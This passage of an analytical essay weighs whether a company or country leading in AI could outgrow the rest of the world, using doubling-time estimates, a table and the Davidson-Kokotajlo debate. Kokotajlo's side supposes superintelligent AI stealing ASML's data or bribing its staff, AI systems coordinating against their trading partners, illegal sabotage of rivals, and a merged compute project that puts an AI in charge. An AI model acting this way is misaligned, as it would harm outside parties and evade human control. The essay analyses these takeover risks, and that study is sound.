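Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion of such capital. After nine doublings it has $512 trillion, more than everyone else. If its monopoly lasts nine months after it acquires the first $1 trillion, its capital must double every month to reach that level in time. Davidson originally estimated that doubling would take about a year once AI reached human level. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

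The deadline matters because rivals who caught up in AI would also have far more factories. They would build more in the next round, learn more from building it and improve their methods faster, so the company would fall further behind.

After a reader questioned his timing, Davidson now thinks the relevant moment is the end of the software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be far above human level and would have had longer to experiment with robots. In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he says the most plausible version has a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital, and robots whose number doubles monthly at first and then faster.

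Even with those numbers, the company would struggle to outgrow the rest of the world. If its $250 billion doubled every month, it would have $16 trillion after six months, or 4% of the $400 trillion the rest of the world has. To pass $400 trillion in those six months, it would need each doubling to take about 13% less time than the one before. Davidson said he would still bet against the company, though he found its success more plausible than before. The task may be somewhat easier than this calculation implies, because the rest of the world wouldn't use all its capital to build more capital.

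### How fast factories can multiply

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, provides a check on these doubling times. Binder used US government records of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could copy itself if machines did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. With current production methods, it could do so about once a year.

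*The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that output would double in six months if robots and computing cost nothing and every machine ran every hour of the week. With realistic costs and construction delays, it estimates that doubling would take nine to 14 months, or longer if people consume part of the output. *The industrial explosion* also estimates a doubling time of about a year with current physical technology. By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

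The next table shows why the difference between a year and a month matters so much. It gives the leader a six-month head start and assumes everyone else makes no progress during that time.

| Time to double | Leader's growth in six months | Country that starts with 25% of world output | Company that starts with $1 trillion of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.4 times | 32% | 0.4% |
| Six months | 2 times | 40% | 0.5% |
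| Three months | 4 times | 57% | 1% |
| One month | 64 times | 96% | 14% |

The last two columns show the leader's share of the world total at the end. A country the size of the United States passes half if its output doubles every three months, but the company stays far below half in every row.

Today's factories can't double in three months, so both leaders would need new technology. Binder deliberately leaves such technology out and regards the estimate as conservative. But growth would start slowly, because today's economy has few of the machines needed. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. A leader with a six-month head start would therefore gain very little if the industrial race began from today's factories.

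Binder also notes that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start quadruples a country's production. That would raise the United States' share of world output from 25% to 57% if others waited two years to begin. But if the others then grew at the same steady rate, its share would stay at 57%. To approach 100%, the United States would need its growth to keep accelerating, as Davidson assumes, or would have to keep its technology from the others.

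Some economists expect much slower growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that "weak links" will restrain a growth explosion. If production requires many different tasks, the ones that improve slowly hold back the rest. Binder replies that people freed from other work could do the remaining tasks. If only one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. That would be more than enough for a country that needs to triple its output relative to everyone else's, but not for the company, which has to grow 400-fold.

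### Could superintelligent AI do without ASML?

Kokotajlo thought Davidson was too cautious. In their exchange, he argued that a country as small as Israel, or even one company, might outgrow the world if it had a six-month lead in a very fast intelligence explosion and nobody attacked it or imposed an effective embargo. But he accepted that a small country with much less compute than the United States would probably lose its lead quickly.

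Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed first about suppliers. Davidson pointed out that a leading AI company would want help from ASML, the maker of chip-printing machines. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the company in second place. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could steal ASML's data, buy the company, or pay its staff and suppliers to change sides, and might then build its own machines within six months.

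Davidson doubted this. He thought ASML kept important knowledge on computers with no internet connection and in its employees' heads, and that its factories had taken many years of its suppliers' output to build. Finding a way to do without ASML would take many months, which is most or all of the lead.

They also disagreed about who would profit from trade. If several AI companies compete for the German factory's business, its owners might keep most of the gains. Kokotajlo expected the AI systems to coordinate instead of undercutting one another. He compared this to European colonialism, when Europeans built factories, mines and railways on other continents without giving the local people most of the benefit.

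The company can outgrow the rest of the world through trade only if its partners accept a very small share of the gains. Suppose it has $1 trillion of capital and everyone else has $400 trillion. If they divide every gain from trade equally, the company may grow very fast at first, but it always stays $399 trillion behind. If it keeps 90% of the gains, it overtakes the others once the total gain reaches about $500 trillion.

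Even in Kokotajlo's extreme scenario, the leading company trades with the outside world for as long as it depends on others. He imagined it selling drugs, games and software to pay for raw materials and labour, while it used its best AI to develop a robot economy that could grow by itself. Once it had enough robots, it would no longer need the money.

The length of the monopoly may matter most. Davidson expected the software intelligence explosion to reach its limits, after which others would get equally good AI and might have years to build their own robots. Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to overlap with the software explosion, so that the leader would already have more than half of the useful capital by the time the explosion ended. He put the chance that superintelligent AI could develop tiny self-copying machines within three months at between 5% and 50%. Davidson agreed that it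 was above 5%.

Kokotajlo also expected a leader to hold its rivals back. Davidson found this plausible for a company, but pointed out that cyberattacks are illegal and that politics usually moves slowly. Kokotajlo replied that companies often break the law when they expect to get away with it, and that some political moves happen very quickly. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* records his example of a company persuading the government to merge all the country's AI compute into one project to beat China. The details of the merger could put that company's managers or its AI in charge. Davidson called prolonged sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument. If the monopoly lasted for years, ASML couldn't simply wait for another customer.

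### Governments and nuclear weapons

Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses by other countries. He notes that a company would have to grow without its own government stepping in, which seems unlikely because an industry that large could quickly produce weapons. The government could tax the company, break it up or take it over long before it had half the world's capital.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that a larger economy doesn't give a country control over nuclear powers. The US economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either, because both could do terrible damage if they retaliated. This is a serious objection to using Bostrom's term, which requires complete world domination.

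Davidson accepted that he should have addressed nuclear deterrence, but replied that an enormous economic lead would probably produce enough new technology to disable an opponent's nuclear forces eventually. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* similarly suggests that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. But a larger economy isn't necessarily that far ahead in technology. The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, which is three doublings, yet US technology is not 90 years ahead, as the same reasoning would imply.

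Davidson also replied that the leader might control the long-term future without conquering anyone. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could leave Russia and North Korea alone and still control nearly everything. Such a claim could also make a temporary lead permanent. Without it, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and others would catch up. But other countries might see what was at stake and try to stop the leader while their nuclear weapons were still effective.
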